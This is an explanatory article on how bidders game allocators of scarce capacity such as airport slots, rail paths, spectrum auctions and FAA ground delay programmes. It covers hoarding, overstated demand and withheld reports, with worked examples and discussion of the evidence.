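# Strategic manipulation of AI systems that allocate scarce shared capacity

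## What allocators of shared capacity do and how they can be gamed

An allocator of shared capacity is the rule, program or model that decides who may use a resource when several parties want it at once. Allocators assign runway slots at busy airports, paths for trains on crowded lines, bands of radio spectrum and hours on shared computers. A bidder is any party that asks for such capacity, whether or not it pays. An allocator can seldom check how much a bidder needs the capacity, so it relies on what bidders report. Bidders can gain by reporting falsely, by holding capacity they do not use, or by coordinating with each other. Economists call this strategic manipulation, though the people who run allocators more often call it gaming.

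### Why capacity needs rationing

Aircraft must keep a safe distance from one another, which limits how many a runway can handle. Nguyen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Airport Slot Scheduling with Fairness Consideration*, uses a planning figure for Singapore's Changi airport of 72 movements an hour on two runways, or one take-off or landing per runway every 100 seconds. Where airlines want more flights than the runways can handle, they need slots. Airport Coordination Limited (ACL), which allocates slots at Heathrow and many other airports, defines a slot in its *Guidance on Slot Allocation and Slot Monitoring* (2026) as permission to use a coordinated airport at a set time on a set date. According to *Worldwide Airport Slots* (2025), a fact sheet from IATA, the airlines' trade association, there were 215 coordinated airports in summer 2025, and about 43% of the world's passengers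 depart from one.

Railways face a similar limit. Trains with different speeds and braking distances share the same track, so each needs a path, the right to run over a stretch of line at a set time. The European Union's rail capacity law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1184* (2026), starts from the premise that a growing part of the network is congested or nearly so, and that the managers of crowded lines will probably be unable to meet every request.

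Two transmitters on one frequency in one area interfere with each other, so governments license many bands to a single user per area. A processor that is busy with one job cannot take others until that job ends. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Dehghan, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off for computing jobs and for electric cars at a charging site. A provider that accepts a task now gains its value but may have to turn away a better one later. Unused capacity also can't be stored, so if an airline leaves its eight o'clock slot empty, no other airline can use that slot at nine.

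### From fixed rules to learned models

Most congested airports outside the United States allocate slots by the fixed rules of the Worldwide Airport Slot Guidelines. *A Slot-Scheduling Mechanism at Congested Airports* (Fairbrother, Zografos and Glazebrook, 2020) describes the order of priority. An airline that used a series of slots properly last season keeps it for the next. New entrants then get half of the remaining slots, if they request that many, and all other requests come last. Under a use-it-or-lose-it rule, an airline that flies too few of the slots in a series loses it. A series has meant at least five slots at the same time on the same weekday. The minimum rises to seven from the northern summer of 2027 at the airports in Saudi Arabia, Australia and New Zealand covered by ACL's *Series of Slots Increasing from 5 to 7 Slots* (2026).

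Human coordinators apply these rules, with some discretion and growing help from software. Seattle–Tacoma airport has chosen a system that tests each day's requests against runway, apron and terminal limits and alerts staff when a limit is reached, according to the trade notice *Veovo selected by Seattle–Tacoma International Airport to strengthen slot coordination* (Airport Improvement, 2026). Staff can accept the excess or propose another time. IATA opposes going much further, arguing that auctions, peak pricing and "computational allocation" bring only cost and complexity. Its members include airlines that hold many of the historic slots, so it has a stake in the current rule.

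An auction allocates capacity by price instead of priority. In June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages commercial spectrum in the United States, auctioned 200 licences for mobile broadband frequencies. Seven bidders won them for about $3.57 billion in total, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026).

An optimisation program takes the requests and capacity limits and searches for the schedule that scores best on a stated measure. Operators of American electricity markets run such programs every day to choose which power plants generate, but their use for airports is still largely a research subject. The usual measure for airports is displacement, the gap between the time an airline requested and the time it gets. Fairbrother and colleagues built a program that first draws up a reference schedule, which spreads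 displacement fairly among airlines while allowing for how crowded their requested times are. Each airline then states which of its flights should absorb its share, and the program adjusts the schedule to meet as many of these wishes as it can. They tested it on real requests from one coordinated airport, with simulated wishes. Because the program measures displacement from the requested time, it will minimise the wrong quantity if an airline requests a time it does not want.

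A learned allocator has a decision rule that its makers fitted to data or trained by trial and error. Nguyen's thesis, for example, allocates airport slots using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Each training run began with a simulated day of 1,000 requests, close to Changi's normal traffic, with peaks around 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. The airport could handle six movements in each five-minute interval. The program took one request that did not fit, checked how much room was left in the neighbouring intervals, and moved the request by up to 30 minutes. It gained reward for each request it placed and lost reward for displacement and for every step it took.

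On 50 unseen days with sharp peaks, the best version placed nearly every request, leaving an average of 0.02 a day unplaced, and moved displaced requests by about ten minutes each. In a later experiment, Nguyen took 2018 flight schedules, cut Changi's capacity, and added a reward for spreading delay evenly among flights. One version raised Jain's fairness index, on which 1 means perfectly even, from about 0.6 to 0.90, but total delay roughly doubled, from 111 to 231 intervals.

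The thesis leaves out series of slots, priority classes and human oversight, all of which matter at a real airport. Nguyen also found no practical application of earlier academic models. The thesis doesn't model gaming, because Nguyen drew the requests from a probability distribution or from past schedules, so no simulated airline could change its request to suit the program.

### Reports, utility and welfare

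A report is what a bidder tells the allocator about its value, need or plans, true or not. In the model of Dehghan and colleagues, a bidder privately knows three things about its task: the value *v* of getting it done, how long it takes, and how much of each resource it uses. It reports all three, truthfully or otherwise. The allocator replies with a decision *x*, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, and a payment *p*. The bidder's utility is the value it receives minus what it pays:

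*U* = *x* · *c* · *v* − *p*

Here *c* is 1 if the reported duration and demand are large enough for the real task, and 0 otherwise. A bidder that understates its job to get served therefore pays and gets nothing of use. Welfare is the total true value of the tasks that the allocator serves in full. It excludes payments because they only move money between parties. An allocator is strategyproof if a truthful report gives a bidder at least as much utility as any false one, whatever its true needs and whatever the other bidders report.

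Suppose two airlines want one slot, which is worth 8 to airline A and 5 to airline B. The airport gives the slot to the higher bidder and charges the winner either its own bid or the loser's. The loser pays nothing and has utility 0.

| Bids | Winner pays its own bid | Winner pays the loser's bid |
|---|---|---|
| A 8, B 5 (both true) | A wins, pays 8, utility 0 | A wins, pays 5, utility 3 |
| A 6, B 5 | A wins, pays 6, utility 2 | A wins, pays 5, utility 3 |
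| A 4, B 5 | B wins, pays 5, utility 0 | B wins, pays 4, utility 1 |
| A 8, B 9 | B wins, pays 9, utility −4 | B wins, pays 8, utility −3 |

When the winner pays its own bid, A gains nothing by bidding its true value of 8 and does better by bidding 6. But A has to guess what B will bid. If it guesses too low and bids 4, B gets the slot and welfare drops from 8 to 5. When the winner pays the loser's bid, A cannot lower its price by bidding less. Its bid determines only whether it wins. A wants to win whenever the price is below 8, and bidding 8 ensures that it does. B cannot gain by misreporting either, since it could win only by paying 8 for a slot worth 5 to it. This second auction is strategyproof, and A's price of 5 is its critical payment, the lowest bid at which it would still have been served.

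The definition only rules out gains from manipulation by a bidder acting alone. If B agrees to bid 0, A gets the slot free, its utility rises from 3 to 8, and it can share the gain with B. The payment also matters, because if an airport gave the slot for free to whichever airline reported the higher value, both would soon report the highest value the form allows.

### Forms of gaming

The main forms are these:

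- Overstating need: a bidder asks for more than it can use because it expects the allocator to cut every request.
- Hoarding: a bidder holds capacity beyond its useful need, to keep the right to it or to keep rivals out.
- Withholding, or supply reduction: a seller offers less than it could, so that the rest fetches a higher price.
- Signalling and collusion: bidders agree, openly or through the pattern of their bids, not to compete for the same items.
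- False-name bidding: one party bids under several identities to collect several shares or to influence the price.
- Misleading a learner: a bidder feeds false reports to an allocator that adjusts to data, in order to change its later decisions.

Overstating need is easiest when no money changes hands. Suppose an allocator short of supplies gives everyone half of what they request. A hospital that needs 10 units gets 5 if it asks for 10, but gets all 10 if it asks for 20. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the American charity GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment in three weeks and had to rely on what the facilities said they needed. The US Government Accountability Office reported concerns that states had asked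 for more than they needed. Those concerns are weaker evidence than a measurement of the overstatement, which would require knowing the states' true need.

A sensible bidder will exaggerate its need only so far. Salamat and colleagues model utility as the amount received up to the true need, minus a penalty for each unit beyond it, because surplus stock costs money to store or goes to waste. If the penalty is half a unit, a hospital that needs 10 units and receives 14 has a utility of 8. How much to exaggerate therefore depends on how hard the bidder expects the allocator to cut requests, and a bidder that guesses wrong can end up worse off than if it had made a moderate request.

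Regulators already treat some of this conduct as an offence. Under Sydney's slot scheme, as ACL summarises it, misuse includes applying for slots without practicable plans to fly them and failing to hand back certain unused slots or transfer them to another operator. The first overstates need, and the second is hoarding. An airline can easily do both by asking for more slots than it needs in the autumn and then keeping them.

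Allocators that learn can also be gamed through the way they update. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025) studies a planner who reassigns graphics processors, rides or mobile clinics each round. A standard method keeps an internal price for the capacity and adjusts it over time. Bidders who can predict the adjustments can choose their current reports to influence later prices. The method is close to optimal when bidders report truthfully, but it causes severe welfare losses when they are strategic.

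### AI in the allocator and AI in the bidder

AI can be used by the allocator or by the bidders, and the two cases raise different problems. When a learned allocator faces human bidders, its rule is a set of numerical weights that nobody can read like a guideline, and if it keeps training on new requests, the bidders' requests help shape that rule. An AI bidder is one whose requests or bids come from a learning algorithm or a language model. When it faces an auction with decades-old rules, the ways to game the auction are the same as before, but a program can try thousands of bids in a simulated copy before it places a real one. Some simulations have learning on both sides, as in the 2025 work on reassigned processors, where the bidders also learned what to report over 1,000 training runs.

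Neither case is typical of the field so far. The software bought for Seattle compares requests with fixed limits, and an electricity market's program solves equations written by engineers. Most recorded gaming has targeted these older kinds of allocators.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Flight and bid records show what bidders did, on a large scale and with real money at stake, but not what the capacity was worth to anyone. The FCC's *Auction 113*, the public record of the June 2026 sale, lists 72 rounds, 17 qualified bidders and seven winners. The figures cannot be used to tell whether any of the ten losing bidders stopped because the price exceeded what the capacity was worth to it or because it had arranged with a rival to stop.

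Enforcement cases can reveal the motive, because investigators can demand emails and question traders. But they are poor evidence of how common a practice is, because a case exists only where somebody noticed the conduct and a regulator thought it worth pursuing. Many cases also end in settlements without any admission.

In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns each participant a value and so can spot any false report immediately. But the setting is less realistic, because participants usually play for small sums over an hour or two, whereas an airline's scheduling department can study the same rule for years.

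A proof covers every report that its model allows, including tricks that nobody has yet tried, but nothing outside the model. The proof of Dehghan and colleagues assumes that a bidder cannot misstate when its task arrives. That is reasonable for a car already parked at the charger, but less so for a job that its owner could submit an hour later. Many proofs also establish something weaker than truthfulness. In the Kelly mechanism, each bidder chooses how much to pay and receives a proportional share of the resource. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) recounts Johari and Tsitsiklis's proof that the resulting welfare is at least 75% of the best possible. The bound applies at equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing its bid alone. Welfare may be lower if bidders collude or are still adjusting their bids.

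Simulations can estimate effects in situations that proofs and records don't cover, but the results depend on the behaviour the researchers program in. Salamat and colleagues compared a planner who takes reports at face value with one who uses only rules that make honest reporting the best strategy. Ignoring false reports could do far more damage than restricting the planner to those rules, and the damage was greatest when supplies were neither very scarce nor plentiful. The simulated bidders knew the rule and always chose the most profitable report. Real hospitals may be more honest, or less able to work out which report is most profitable, and either would narrow the gap between the two planners.

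## Airport slots: what flight records show about hoarding

An airline can hoard slots by flying nearly empty planes, or by scheduling more flights than it means to operate and cancelling as many as the rules allow. Flight records don't include airlines' reasons, so researchers infer them from aircraft sizes, cancellation rates and airlines' responses when governments relaxed the rules. All of this evidence comes from slots allocated by fixed rules, not by learned allocators.

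### How an airline gets and keeps a slot

Coordinators allocate slots twice a year, for the summer and winter seasons. IATA's *Slots White Paper* (2024) describes the sequence. The airport declares how many takeoffs and landings it can handle. About six months before the season starts, the coordinator spends roughly six weeks matching airlines' requests to that capacity. Over the next four months, airlines swap slots, move flights by a few minutes and return slots that don't fit the ones they got at the other end of the route. The coordinator offers returned slots to the next airline on the waiting list. On the day of the flight, air traffic controllers ration runway time through separate delay programmes.

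The priority for existing holders is called historic rights, or grandfather rights among economists. To keep a series for the same season a year later, an airline must have used at least 80% of it. Otherwise the series goes back into the coordinator's pool. An airline that keeps passing the 80% test can hold a series indefinitely.

A slot doesn't tie its holder to a route (Kösters, Meier and Sieg 2023, *Effects of the use-it-or-lose-it rule on airline strategy and climate*), so an airline can protect a slot it values for long-haul service by using it for a short flight. Some slots are valuable enough to make this worthwhile. Oman Air paid $75 million for a pair at Heathrow in 2016 (Adler, Andreana and De Jong 2026, *Estimating the societal value of airport slots*).

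Suppose an airline holds one weekly slot for a 30-week summer season, so it has to use the slot at least 24 times. After 20 flights, demand collapses. Each further flight costs €12,000 in fuel, crew time and charges and brings in €2,000 in fares, a loss of €10,000. The airline expects the series to earn €100,000 next summer if it keeps it. (All the amounts are invented.)

| Flights in the last ten weeks | Loss this summer | Profit from the series next summer | Net result |
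|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | €0 (series lost) | €0 |
| 4 | €40,000 | €100,000 | €60,000 |
| 10 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 |

The airline does best by operating four of the flights nearly empty and cancelling the other six. It would do the same for any series worth more than €40,000, counting any benefit from keeping a rival out. If a competitor in that slot would take €50,000 a year from the airline's other flights, the four flights are worth flying even when the series earns nothing.

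With a 50% threshold, the airline would need only 15 flights, which it has already made, so it would cancel the remaining ten. With a 95% threshold, it would need 29 and would fly nine more at a loss of €90,000 to save the €100,000. A stricter rule therefore produces more empty flights once demand has fallen. However, an airline that expects a 95% threshold has reason to request fewer series in the first place, a benefit the example leaves out.

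### Small aircraft at four American airports

Coordinators allocate slots at all of Europe's major airports, so European data offer no good comparison group. The United States limits slots at only a few airports, so researchers can compare those with other large airports. Fukui (2012), in *Do carriers abuse the slot system to inhibit airport capacity usage?*, ran regressions on American domestic routes. A regression estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other measured factors constant. An airline that flies mainly to keep its slots has no reason to use a large aircraft, so frequent flights on small aircraft would suggest hoarding. Kösters and colleagues report that Fukui found that airlines used smaller aircraft where they held more slots.

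At LaGuardia in New York and O'Hare in Chicago, Fukui found what the paper calls "potential evidence" of hoarding. At Washington National and New York's Kennedy, that evidence was limited to shorter routes. This fits with airlines running flights to keep their slots, since a short flight burns less fuel and ties up the aircraft and crew for less time.

The word "potential" is apt because a regression of this kind cannot separate hoarding from ordinary scheduling. Business travellers between nearby cities will pay for a choice of departure times, so an airline that serves them well will fly small aircraft often and need many slots. Small aircraft and large slot holdings could therefore go together even if the airline had no wish to shut out rivals. Kösters and colleagues cite a 2012 study by the US Government Accountability Office that found more frequent flights, smaller aircraft and emptier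 cabins at slot-controlled airports. Emptier cabins are more direct evidence of waste, but frequent service also usually leaves more seats unsold. Neither study counted the flights that airlines would have dropped if doing so had not put their slots at risk.

### Lufthansa's 18,000 flights

The pandemic was the best chance to observe slot-saving flights, because demand fell while airlines kept their rights. European air traffic dropped by as much as 68% in March and April 2020, and the European Union suspended the 80% rule until March 2021. It then set the threshold at 50% for a year and excused airlines where government restrictions made a service unsustainable.

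The best-known figure for wasted flights comes from Carsten Spohr, Lufthansa's chief executive, who said that the company had to operate "18,000 additional, unnecessary flights during the winter, purely to secure our slots". Kösters and colleagues trace the remark to a 2021 article in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, though it drew most of its publicity in 2022. Spread over a 21-week winter season, 18,000 flights would be about 120 a day.

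Outsiders can check very little of this. Spohr was describing a plan for a season still under way, and "unnecessary" can mean several things. An airline flies some routes at a loss because they bring passengers to its long-haul services, or because it needs the aircraft and crew at the other end. Flight records would show that an aircraft flew, and booking data might show that it was nearly empty, but only the company's planners could say whether they would have cancelled the flight under a looser rule. Lufthansa also had a reason to give a large number, because it would benefit from a looser rule. The remark is therefore poor evidence of the practice's scale, but it is good evidence that the practice existed, since few companies would invent a story in which they burn fuel for no purpose.

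### When extra flights hurt passengers

Sheng, Li and Fu (2019) modeled this behavior in *Modeling the effects of airline slot hoarding behavior under the grandfather rights*. They found that an airline flies just to keep its slots only when demand is very low relative to the airport's capacity. When it does, it uses smaller aircraft, charges higher fares and carries more passengers. At a publicly owned airport, the rule doesn't reduce welfare unless passengers place little value on frequent flights.

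Kösters and colleagues extended this model to ask where the extra flights go. They give one airline a monopoly at a hub, with all *M* of its slots, and let it serve a short route and a long one. On each route the fare *p* depends on the number of flights *f* and passengers *q*:

*p* = *ω* + *γf* − *bq*

Here *ω* is what passengers would pay for a basic service and *γ* is how much more they will pay for each added flight, since more departures make it more likely that one suits them. The last term means the airline must lower its fare to fill more seats. The airline also pays the airport a fee for each passenger and bears a scheduling cost that grows with the square of the number of flights. The use-it-or-lose-it rule adds only the condition that flights on the two routes total at least *θM*, where *θ* is the required share of slots, normally 0.8.

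The rule changes nothing if the airline would fly enough to meet the condition anyway. Otherwise, the airline adds just enough flights to meet it, most of them on the short route, where scheduling costs are lower. With the values the paper uses for its welfare chart, about 69 of every 100 extra flights go to the short route.

The airline loses money on these flights. Passengers gain, because the wider choice of departures is worth more to them than the rise in fares, and the airport collects more fees. Welfare, the sum of passengers' gains and the profits of the airline and airport, rises at first because a monopolist offers fewer flights than would be best for everyone, and the rule pushes it towards the best number. Welfare falls below its starting point only when the rule requires far more flights than the airline wants, about four times as many with the chart's values. Under an 80% rule,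 that means the airline wants to use only a fifth of its slots.

These reassuring results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Kösters and colleagues assume that every aircraft is full, so airlines in their model save slots by flying small, full aircraft, not the nearly empty jets that started the public argument. Passengers' gains come entirely from frequency, and an earlier model by Sieg alone, which left out frequency and aircraft size, found lower welfare. Kösters and colleagues advise caution because most airports have more than one airline and nobody knows whether the rule binds often or only in a crisis.

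The sum also leaves out emissions. Kösters and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems within Europe, because the EU caps total emissions from flights inside the area, so any extra flight forces a cut somewhere else. The global offsetting scheme for aviation excludes domestic flights, so it would not cover slot-saving flights within the United States or China.

The larger omission is competition, since an airline that holds every slot has no rivals to exclude. Sheng and colleagues did model competition and found that the incentive to hoard falls as the number of airlines rises, but only for airlines with equal access to slots, and historic rights make access unequal.

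Adler and colleagues estimated how much passengers in Europe and North America value lower fares, more flights and direct routes, then used these estimates in a model of competing airlines to simulate a regulator cutting slots at major hubs. Mild cuts barely affected airline profits because the remaining airlines had more market power and could raise fares. Passengers lost more than the environment gained. The result suggests that incumbents would also lose little if they caused a similar shortage by hoarding, much as a seller in an auction can profit from offering less than it has.

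### Cancelled flights in Australia

The 20% allowance encourages the opposite tactic of scheduling extra flights and then cancelling them. *Slot Misuse and its Impact* (Webber, 2023) compiles two decades of data on Australian domestic cancellations.

| Airport | 2003 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Melbourne | 0.6% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Brisbane | 0.6% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
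| Perth | 0.3% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Canberra | 1.2% | 2.4% | 5.3% |

On the Sydney–Melbourne route in 2023, Jetstar cancelled 11.4% of its flights, Virgin Australia 9.0% and Qantas 8.4%. Regional Express, a smaller competitor, cancelled 2.3%. Bad weather at either airport would have affected all four airlines, so it cannot explain a gap that wide.

Hoarding is one possible explanation for the cancellations. An airline with a dense timetable can also save money by cancelling a half-empty flight and moving its passengers to the next one, whether or not a slot is at stake. Webber stresses that cancelling is the only way an airline can make a large change to its capacity at less than about six months' notice, and that airlines increasingly cancel when demand is lower than expected or costs rise. Staff shortages and mechanical faults also cause cancellations. The slot rule matters because it lets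 an airline cancel up to a fifth of a series and still deny the time to a rival. But even Jetstar's cancellation rate is not much more than half of what the rule allows, which would be surprising if airlines routinely padded their schedules up to the limit.

The rise was also not specific to Sydney, where slots are scarcest. Canberra's cancellation rate matched Sydney's in 2023. Rates at every pair of airports moved closely together, which Webber attributes to the fact that a cancelled departure at one airport is a cancelled arrival at another. The Australian Federation of Travel Agents hosts the report on its website. Travel agents have a stake in the conclusion, because Webber counts their losses among the costs of cancellation and argues for raising the threshold to 95%. That stake gives more reason to doubt Webber's interpretation than the cancellation figures.

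### A British test in 2026

If airlines fly many aircraft only to save slots, they should readily accept an offer to return the slots and keep the rights to them. The British government made such an offer for summer 2026 in response to what ACL, the slot coordinator, calls the "fuel situation". Airlines could return up to 5% of the slots they held at an airport by July, and another 5% by October. ACL's *Utilisation of the UK Governments alleviation related to fuel Situation (NS26)* (2026) records how airlines used the offer at nine airports.

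| Airport | Slots held | Returned in the first round | Returned in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heathrow | 290,677 | 3,746 (1.29%) | 948 (0.33%) |
| Gatwick | 178,148 | 725 (0.41%) | 704 (0.40%) |
| Manchester | 132,987 | 281 (0.21%) | 52 (0.04%) |
| Stansted | 125,510 | 23 (0.02%) | 10 (0.01%) |
| All nine airports | 970,278 | 5,276 (0.54%) | 2,288 (0.24%) |

Across both rounds, airlines gave back 7,564 slots, or 0.78% of their holdings and about 8% of what the government would have accepted. At Heathrow, 67 of the 83 airlines returned none, including Lufthansa, which held 5,820 slots. A few carriers returned all or nearly all the slots they were allowed to. Virgin Atlantic returned 606 of a permitted 672 Heathrow slots in the first round, Middle East Airlines returned all 42 of its allowance, and Qatar Airways returned 176 of 177 in the second round. British Airways accounted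 for 44% of all slots returned.

The low total counts against the idea that British airports were full of slot-saving flights that summer, but it is weaker evidence about hoarding in general. An airline that expected to use 85 or 90 of every 100 slots was already safe under the 80% rule and gained nothing from the relief, even if it had asked for more slots than it needed. Summer is also the busy season, and in the model of Sheng and colleagues, airlines fly just to keep their slots only when demand is weak. An airline that holds a slot to keep a competitor out also has a strong reason to refuse the offer, because the coordinator may lend a returned slot to that competitor. The test therefore could not detect airlines that thought their empty flights were worth the money.

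### Why else a slot goes unused

Kösters and colleagues cite research by Madas and Zografos, who found that up to 20% of allocated slots went unused at airports that were short of slots. Madas and Zografos attributed this to a mismatch between slots at the two ends of a route. An airline with an evening slot in Frankfurt but no matching slot in London cannot use the Frankfurt slot, and may keep it while waiting for one in London. Air Cargo Week reported that the MIT engineer Amedeo Odoni, in a study for the European airports' association, estimated that up to 10% of slots at Europe's most congested airports may go to waste each year. Neither figure shows how many slots airlines left idle on purpose.

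European airports declare the number of movements they can handle in bad weather, while American airports schedule for good weather. On a clear day, a European runway may therefore have spare time that no airline could have requested as a slot, so a quiet runway is not necessarily evidence of hoarding.

Better data would help to separate these causes. Airports Council International (ACI), the airports' trade association, complains in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators that coordinators do not identify slot series consistently. With comparable records for each series, researchers could check whether many series end the season just above 80% use and few just below it, as they should if airlines fly to keep their slots. Weather and broken aircraft would not produce this pattern.

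### The dispute over reform

ACI's global body released a white paper in September 2026 calling for new slot rules, according to TTR Weekly's *ACI World challenges airport slot system* (2026). ACI bases its case on the growth of the system, which is more than 50 years old. The number of fully coordinated airports rose from about 170 in 2015 to 214 in summer 2026. In the conference paper, ACI (2026) objects that the 80% test measures whether an airline used a slot but not how well, so the airline can keep the slot indefinitely after the original reason for granting it has gone.

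ACI wants regular reviews of whether each historic series still makes efficient use of the airport, with criteria that airlines know in advance. Series that fail would return to the pool in a later season. ACI also wants airlines to disclose slot trades that involve money or anything else of value. Unlike some economists, it does not ask for auctions.

In its 2024 white paper, IATA defends historic rights on the grounds that airlines will not invest in aircraft and routes without knowing where they can fly and for how long. It also argues that slot rules need to match around the world because every flight needs a slot at both ends. IATA wants regulators to scrutinize airports more closely, since an airport that declares too little capacity creates scarcity. ACI World (2024) replied that airports already have a natural incentive to accommodate more passengers.

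Airports have a stake in the dispute, as IATA's members do, because they earn money from each passenger and would like fuller and larger aircraft in each slot. IATA's point about certainty is a good argument for some lasting right to slots, but not for the 80% threshold in particular, since an airline that really uses its slots would also keep them at 95%. No usage threshold can distinguish a full aircraft from an empty one, and ACI's reviews address that weakness. But ACI also promises that reviewers will not judge individual routes or services, and it is hard to see how else they would recognise a flight operated only to keep a slot. Airlines could game any simple substitute, such as seats per flight, perhaps by flying larger empty aircraft.

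The European Union has been slow to reform its slot rules. The Commission proposed changes to the 1993 slot regulation in 2011, but member states blocked them in the Council. In April 2024 the Commission began a fitness check of the laws on slots, ground handling and airport charges, according to ERA's *EC Fitness Check on airport regulations* (2024), and it opened a public consultation in the summer of 2025. In October 2026 the European airports' association was still pressing for new rules, according to *Studie zu knapp 6000 Strecken* (2026) on the German news site airliners.de. The association cited an analysis by the consultancy Oxera, which found that competition and capacity affect fares more than airport charges do. Britain's relief for summer 2026 loosened the slot-use rule for one season but kept historic rights and the 80% threshold.

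## Flight delays and rail paths: what operators withhold from the allocator

A storm can halve the number of aircraft an airport can land. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, then has to ration landing times within hours. It relies on airlines to report which flights are delayed or cancelled, but until the late 1990s its rationing rule penalized them for reporting either. Railways have a similar problem because they rely on train operators to give back paths they won't use.

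### Why airlines kept quiet

Until 1981, aircraft took off when they were ready and circled over a congested airport until they could land or ran low on fuel. After the controllers' strike that year, the FAA introduced ground delay programmes, which hold aircraft at their departure airports because waiting on the ground is cheaper and safer than circling. If an airport that normally handles 60 landings an hour can handle only 30, the FAA has to decide which flights get those 30 slots and in what order.

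An early algorithm for assigning landing slots, called Grover-Jack, ordered flights by their latest estimated arrival times. *Optimization Model with Fairness Objective for Air Traffic Management* (Butler, 1998) gives the example of a flight due at 7:00 that has a mechanical fault and will be 30 minutes late, on a day when bad weather limits the airport to six landings an hour. If the airline reports the fault, the flight drops down the queue and gets another 40 minutes of weather delay, so it lands at 8:10. The industry called this the double penalty.

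Airlines gained little by cancelling either. In another of Butler's examples, with eleven flights, airline A cancels one flight and total delay falls from 85 minutes to 50, but A saves only 10 of those 35 minutes while airline B saves 20. Once A reported a problem, the system could also drop the flight from its list, and A could no longer put another of its own flights in that slot. If A said nothing, it kept the slot, which went unused if A had no other flight ready, even though landing slots were scarcest at those hours.

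Officials knew that airlines withheld information. *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013) quotes the FAA's own later description, which says the airlines "would simply not send in information" that would hurt them. It also quotes a 1996 memo in which the Department of Transportation asked whether it could detect an airline holding a slot it didn't plan to use, and raised the possibility that airlines would invent flights to hold slots. These accounts are good evidence that airlines had an incentive to withhold information and that officials saw them respond to it, but they don't measure how many reports airlines withheld.

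### Rationing by the original schedule

The FAA's replacement, in use since 1998, has two steps. The first, ration-by-schedule, assigns the reduced number of slots in the order of the published timetable, so an airline doesn't lose its place when a flight is late. In the second, each airline can rearrange its flights among its own slots.

The second step, Compression, fills the slots that cancellations and further delays leave empty. It starts with the earliest empty slot and assigns it to a later flight of the same airline that can use it. If there is none, the slot goes to the first flight of any other airline that can. The airline that gave up the slot receives the one this flight leaves behind, and the process repeats from that slot. It ends when no flight can use the remaining empty slots.

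Suppose five flights are due between 9:00 and 9:15, and a storm cuts the airport to one landing every ten minutes, starting at 9:00. Airline A operates A1 and A2, airline B operates B1 and B2, and airline C operates C1. No flight can land before its scheduled time. A1 then develops a fault and cannot land before 9:20.

| Flight | Scheduled | Grover-Jack, A reports the fault | Grover-Jack, A says nothing | Ration-by-schedule, A reports the fault | Compression, after B cancels B1 |
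|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9:00 | 9:40 | 9:20 | 9:20 | 9:20 |
| B1 | 9:00 | 9:00 | 9:10 | 9:10 | – |
| A2 | 9:00 | 9:10 | 9:00 | 9:00 | 9:00 |
| C1 | 9:10 | 9:20 | 9:30 | 9:30 | 9:10 |
| B2 | 9:15 | 9:30 | 9:40 | 9:40 | 9:30 |

If A reports the fault under Grover-Jack, A1 goes to the back of the queue and A's two flights land a total of 50 minutes late. If A doesn't report it, A gets the 9:00 and 9:20 slots and swaps its flights, so A2 lands on time and A1 lands 20 minutes late, which is only the delay caused by the fault. Withholding the report therefore cuts A's total delay by 30 minutes and adds 30 minutes to the combined delay of B and C.

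Ration-by-schedule gives A the 9:00 and 9:20 slots whether it reports the fault or not, so A has no reason to hide it.

B now cancels B1, which frees the 9:10 slot. B2 can't land before 9:15, and A1 is still under repair, so Compression moves C1 up from 9:30 to 9:10. B receives the 9:30 slot in exchange, and B2 moves into it from 9:40. If B had hidden the cancellation, the 9:10 slot would have gone unused, B2 would have landed ten minutes later, and C1 would have landed twenty minutes later.

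Schummer and Vohra cite an estimate that improvements to the allocation method saved airlines $65 million a year in 1998 and 1999. That figure covers the total value of better slot use, without separating out the part that came from airlines reporting more honestly.

### Manipulations that remain

For fifteen years the FAA and the airlines assumed that Compression rewarded honesty. Schummer and Vohra then proved part of this by showing that no airline can gain by misreporting when its flights could land. When the algorithm considers a flight for an empty slot, it uses the airline's report only to determine whether the flight is eligible. Overstating how early a flight can land may get it a slot it can't use, and ruling out a slot it could make leaves it in a later one than it would otherwise have had.

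The proof assumes that an airline is better off only if at least one of its flights lands earlier and none lands later. In practice, an airline would delay a half-empty regional jet to reduce the delay on a full flight with many connecting passengers. The proof also treats the reassignment as a single event, but the FAA may run Compression every hour or even every 15 minutes as conditions change.

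Schummer and Vohra found, however, that Compression fails to deter airlines from hiding empty slots. In their example, seven slots are numbered in order of time. Airline A owns slots 1 and 3, and airline B owns slot 2. Cancellations have left all three empty. Four flights hold slots 4 to 7.

| Flight | Earliest slot it can use | Slot before Compression | Slot if A reports honestly | Slot if A hides slot 1 |
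|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's flight | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B's first flight | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| A's flight | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| B's second flight | 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

A hides slot 1 by pretending that a cancelled flight will still use it. If A is honest, B's second flight takes slot 1 and A receives slot 7 in return, which is useless to it. B then trades its empty slot 2 to C for slot 4, which A's remaining flight needed. If A hides slot 1, B uses slot 2 for its flight, and C has to trade with A instead. A's remaining flight then lands one slot earlier, and each of the other three flights lands one slot later.

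In *Which Plane Lands Last?* (2012), an article in his business school's magazine, Kellogg Insight, Schummer doubted that an airline would withhold a cancellation this way. The airline would have to compute when doing so helps it, and the FAA would eventually notice that the flight had never taken off. Detection is the stronger obstacle, because the computation is modest, and Butler describes software that already gave airlines the same picture of demand as the FAA's specialists and let them test alternatives. But the airline would also need to know its rivals' cancellations before deciding whether to report its own. Schummer and Vohra leave open the empirical question of how common such opportunities are.

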